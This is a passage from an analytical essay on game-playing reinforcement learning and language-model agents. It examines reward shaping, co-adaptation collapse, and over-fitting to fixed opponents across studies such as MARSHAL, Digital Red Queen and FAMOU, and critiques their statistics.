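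Some added rewards are harmless in this respect. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that equilibria stay the same if the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero once the game is over, these payments add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so no player can gain by changing them. Singh notes that the reward for tiles roughly has this form. However, the agents keep their points for tiles and locks when the game ends, so the total still depends on how they played.

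Other kinds of reward can change the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that paying each player the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

The added rewards therefore make Singh's claim possible, but there is little reason to believe it. Holding and locking tiles is also how an agent wins. When Singh removed the reward for winning and kept the other two, the agent still beat the random player in 87.1% of games, so pursuing these rewards doesn't normally produce a policy that loses to random moves. Singh doesn't report the direct test, which would be to freeze each agent in the collapsed pair and train a new opponent against it on the same rewards. The pair may just as well have been partway through a cycle.

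### A remedy scored against its own practice opponent

When its opponent moved at random in 20% of training episodes, Pink won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player over ten runs, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. Singh presents this as restored generalisation, but each run included about 2,400 training episodes against the random player, so the score doesn't show how Pink would do against an opponent it had not met. The average is also only slightly higher than the 73.5% that the original agent had reached by episode 8,000 without such practice.

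The remedy probably helped against the random player. Singh's statistical test overstates the evidence, because it compares the ten runs with the remedy to 21.6%, the result of a single run without it, as if that figure were exact. If runs without the remedy vary as much as runs with it (a standard deviation of 12.6 points), a result of 21.6% would still be about four standard deviations below the average with the remedy. But they may vary more, and one run can't show how often the collapse happens or whether Pink would have recovered with further training.

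Singh also found a correlation of 0.47 between Pink's win rate during training and its win rate against the random player, and concluded that the training score is a noisy but useful guide once the remedy is in place. With ten runs, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The training win rates may also count the random episodes, in which case a Pink that was better against random moves would automatically have a better training score. Pink's training win rates averaged 57.7%, close to the 55.4% it would average with those episodes counted if it won half its games against Green and 77% of the random episodes.

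Singh never paired Pink from one run with Green from another, so there is no cross-play result for this game. The ten runs with the remedy would have been enough for a cross-play matrix, in which lopsided results in individual pairings would probably be more informative than the average across all pairings. One could investigate the original collapse by training several runs without the remedy and playing the agents from episode 12,000 against other runs' agents from episode 8,000. If the later agents lost to nearly all of the earlier ones, they had lost general skill, whether through co-adaptation or another training fault.

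### When the opponent never changes

Over-fitting doesn't require co-adaptation. An agent that trains against a fixed opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's habits, and its training score then rises instead of staying at 50%. An early example comes from a simulated robot air-hockey competition. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent only against the organisers' baseline player and another by self-play against a growing pool of frozen opponents that included the baseline. These were the average scores over 20 matches:

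| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

If goal margins reflected a single kind of strength, the baseline-trained agent should have beaten the self-play agent by about eight goals, but it lost by nearly fourteen. The baseline never learned, so only the agent trained against it over-fitted. With one agent of each kind, the exact margins may be partly due to luck, but a reversal this large is hard to explain by differences in general skill.

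In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tic-tac-toe, one by self-play and the other against a fixed program that searches ahead by playing out possible games. They then tested both on tic-tac-toe and five other games. Scores run from 0 for the worst performance observed to 100 for perfect play. Where two scores are given, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

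| Test game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 |
| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 |
| Leduc poker | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 |
| Small Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 |
| Larger Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 |

The model trained against a fixed opponent was better at tic-tac-toe, where the test opponents included that same program. It was worse at most other games, though better when moving second in both kinds of poker. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fixed opponents cause over-fitting and that self-play is essential for policies that generalise. However, "generalise" here means playing a different game. A model could carry its skills over to Connect Four and still lose to an unfamiliar style of tic-tac-toe, or the reverse.

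A second comparison used two models trained on Kuhn poker, one through self-play and the other against a fixed opponent. The self-play model scored slightly higher at Kuhn poker, and the fixed-opponent model scored exactly 0.00 in all five other games. These uniform zeros look more like a general breakdown than a strategy fitted to one opponent. In these experiments, an illegal or badly formatted move ended the game with a heavy penalty, so a model that had stopped giving valid answers in unfamiliar games might well score zero in all of them.

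The fixed opponent in that comparison was also unusual because it played the equilibrium strategy. In the penalty game, a kicker facing an equilibrium keeper does equally well on either side, so it can't learn from the results which side to choose. An equilibrium poker player still punishes some mistakes, but many different strategies do equally well against it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about fixed opponents with exploitable habits.

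### Strategies that language models write as programs

Training against fixed opponents also causes over-fitting when a language model writes the strategy as program code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. Of the human-written programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

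When each new program also had to compete against earlier winners, the programs became better against unfamiliar programs written by humans. Programs from different runs also behaved more alike, although their code did not become more similar, so a cross-play test between such runs would be less demanding.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) applied this approach to a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program of 500 to 1,700 lines after seeing its results against each opponent. Two existing systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, kept the same five opponents throughout. The paper's own system, FAMOU, added its best programs to the set of opponents, gave more weight to the hardest opponent and retested promising programs over more games. Each system ran three times with each of two language models.

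The final test used the five opponents from training and five new ones, with 20 games against each. Li and colleagues give both win rates for three of the six combinations, and those for the other three can be calculated from the overall averages.

| System and language model | Five seen opponents | Five unseen opponents | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
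| FAMOU, Gemini | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek had the best score against seen opponents but won barely a third of its games against new ones. Li and colleagues attribute FAMOU's smaller drop to its changing set of opponents. That explanation fits the DeepSeek results, but with Gemini, FAMOU had the largest drop of the three systems, even though it won the most games against both seen and new opponents.

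Li and colleagues' rough strength ratings suggest that the unseen opponents were not harder than the seen ones. Four of the seen opponents have ratings of 85% to 100%, and the unseen ones range from 53% to 96%, though the two sets of ratings may not use the same scale. It is also unclear which part of FAMOU helped. In single runs with Gemini, removing the longer rechecks lowered the combined score for wins and margins from 0.521 to 0.385, while keeping the opponents fixed lowered it only to 0.450, so better selection of programs may have mattered more than new opponents.

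Li and colleagues also held a 6-by-6 tournament of 1,800 games among the best programs from the six combinations, with 20 games for each of the 30 pairings of different entrants in each of three runs. FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, at 69.8%. OpenEvolve with DeepSeek beat ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek head to head, although it had scored lower against the ten test opponents, so the choice of opponents affected the ranking.

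Like the MAESTRO tournament, this one only matched different methods against each other, so it can't measure a cross-play drop. A public competition at the AAMAS 2026 conference provides stronger evidence of general skill. A FAMOU program finished first there in the round-robin on physical boats and third in simulation.
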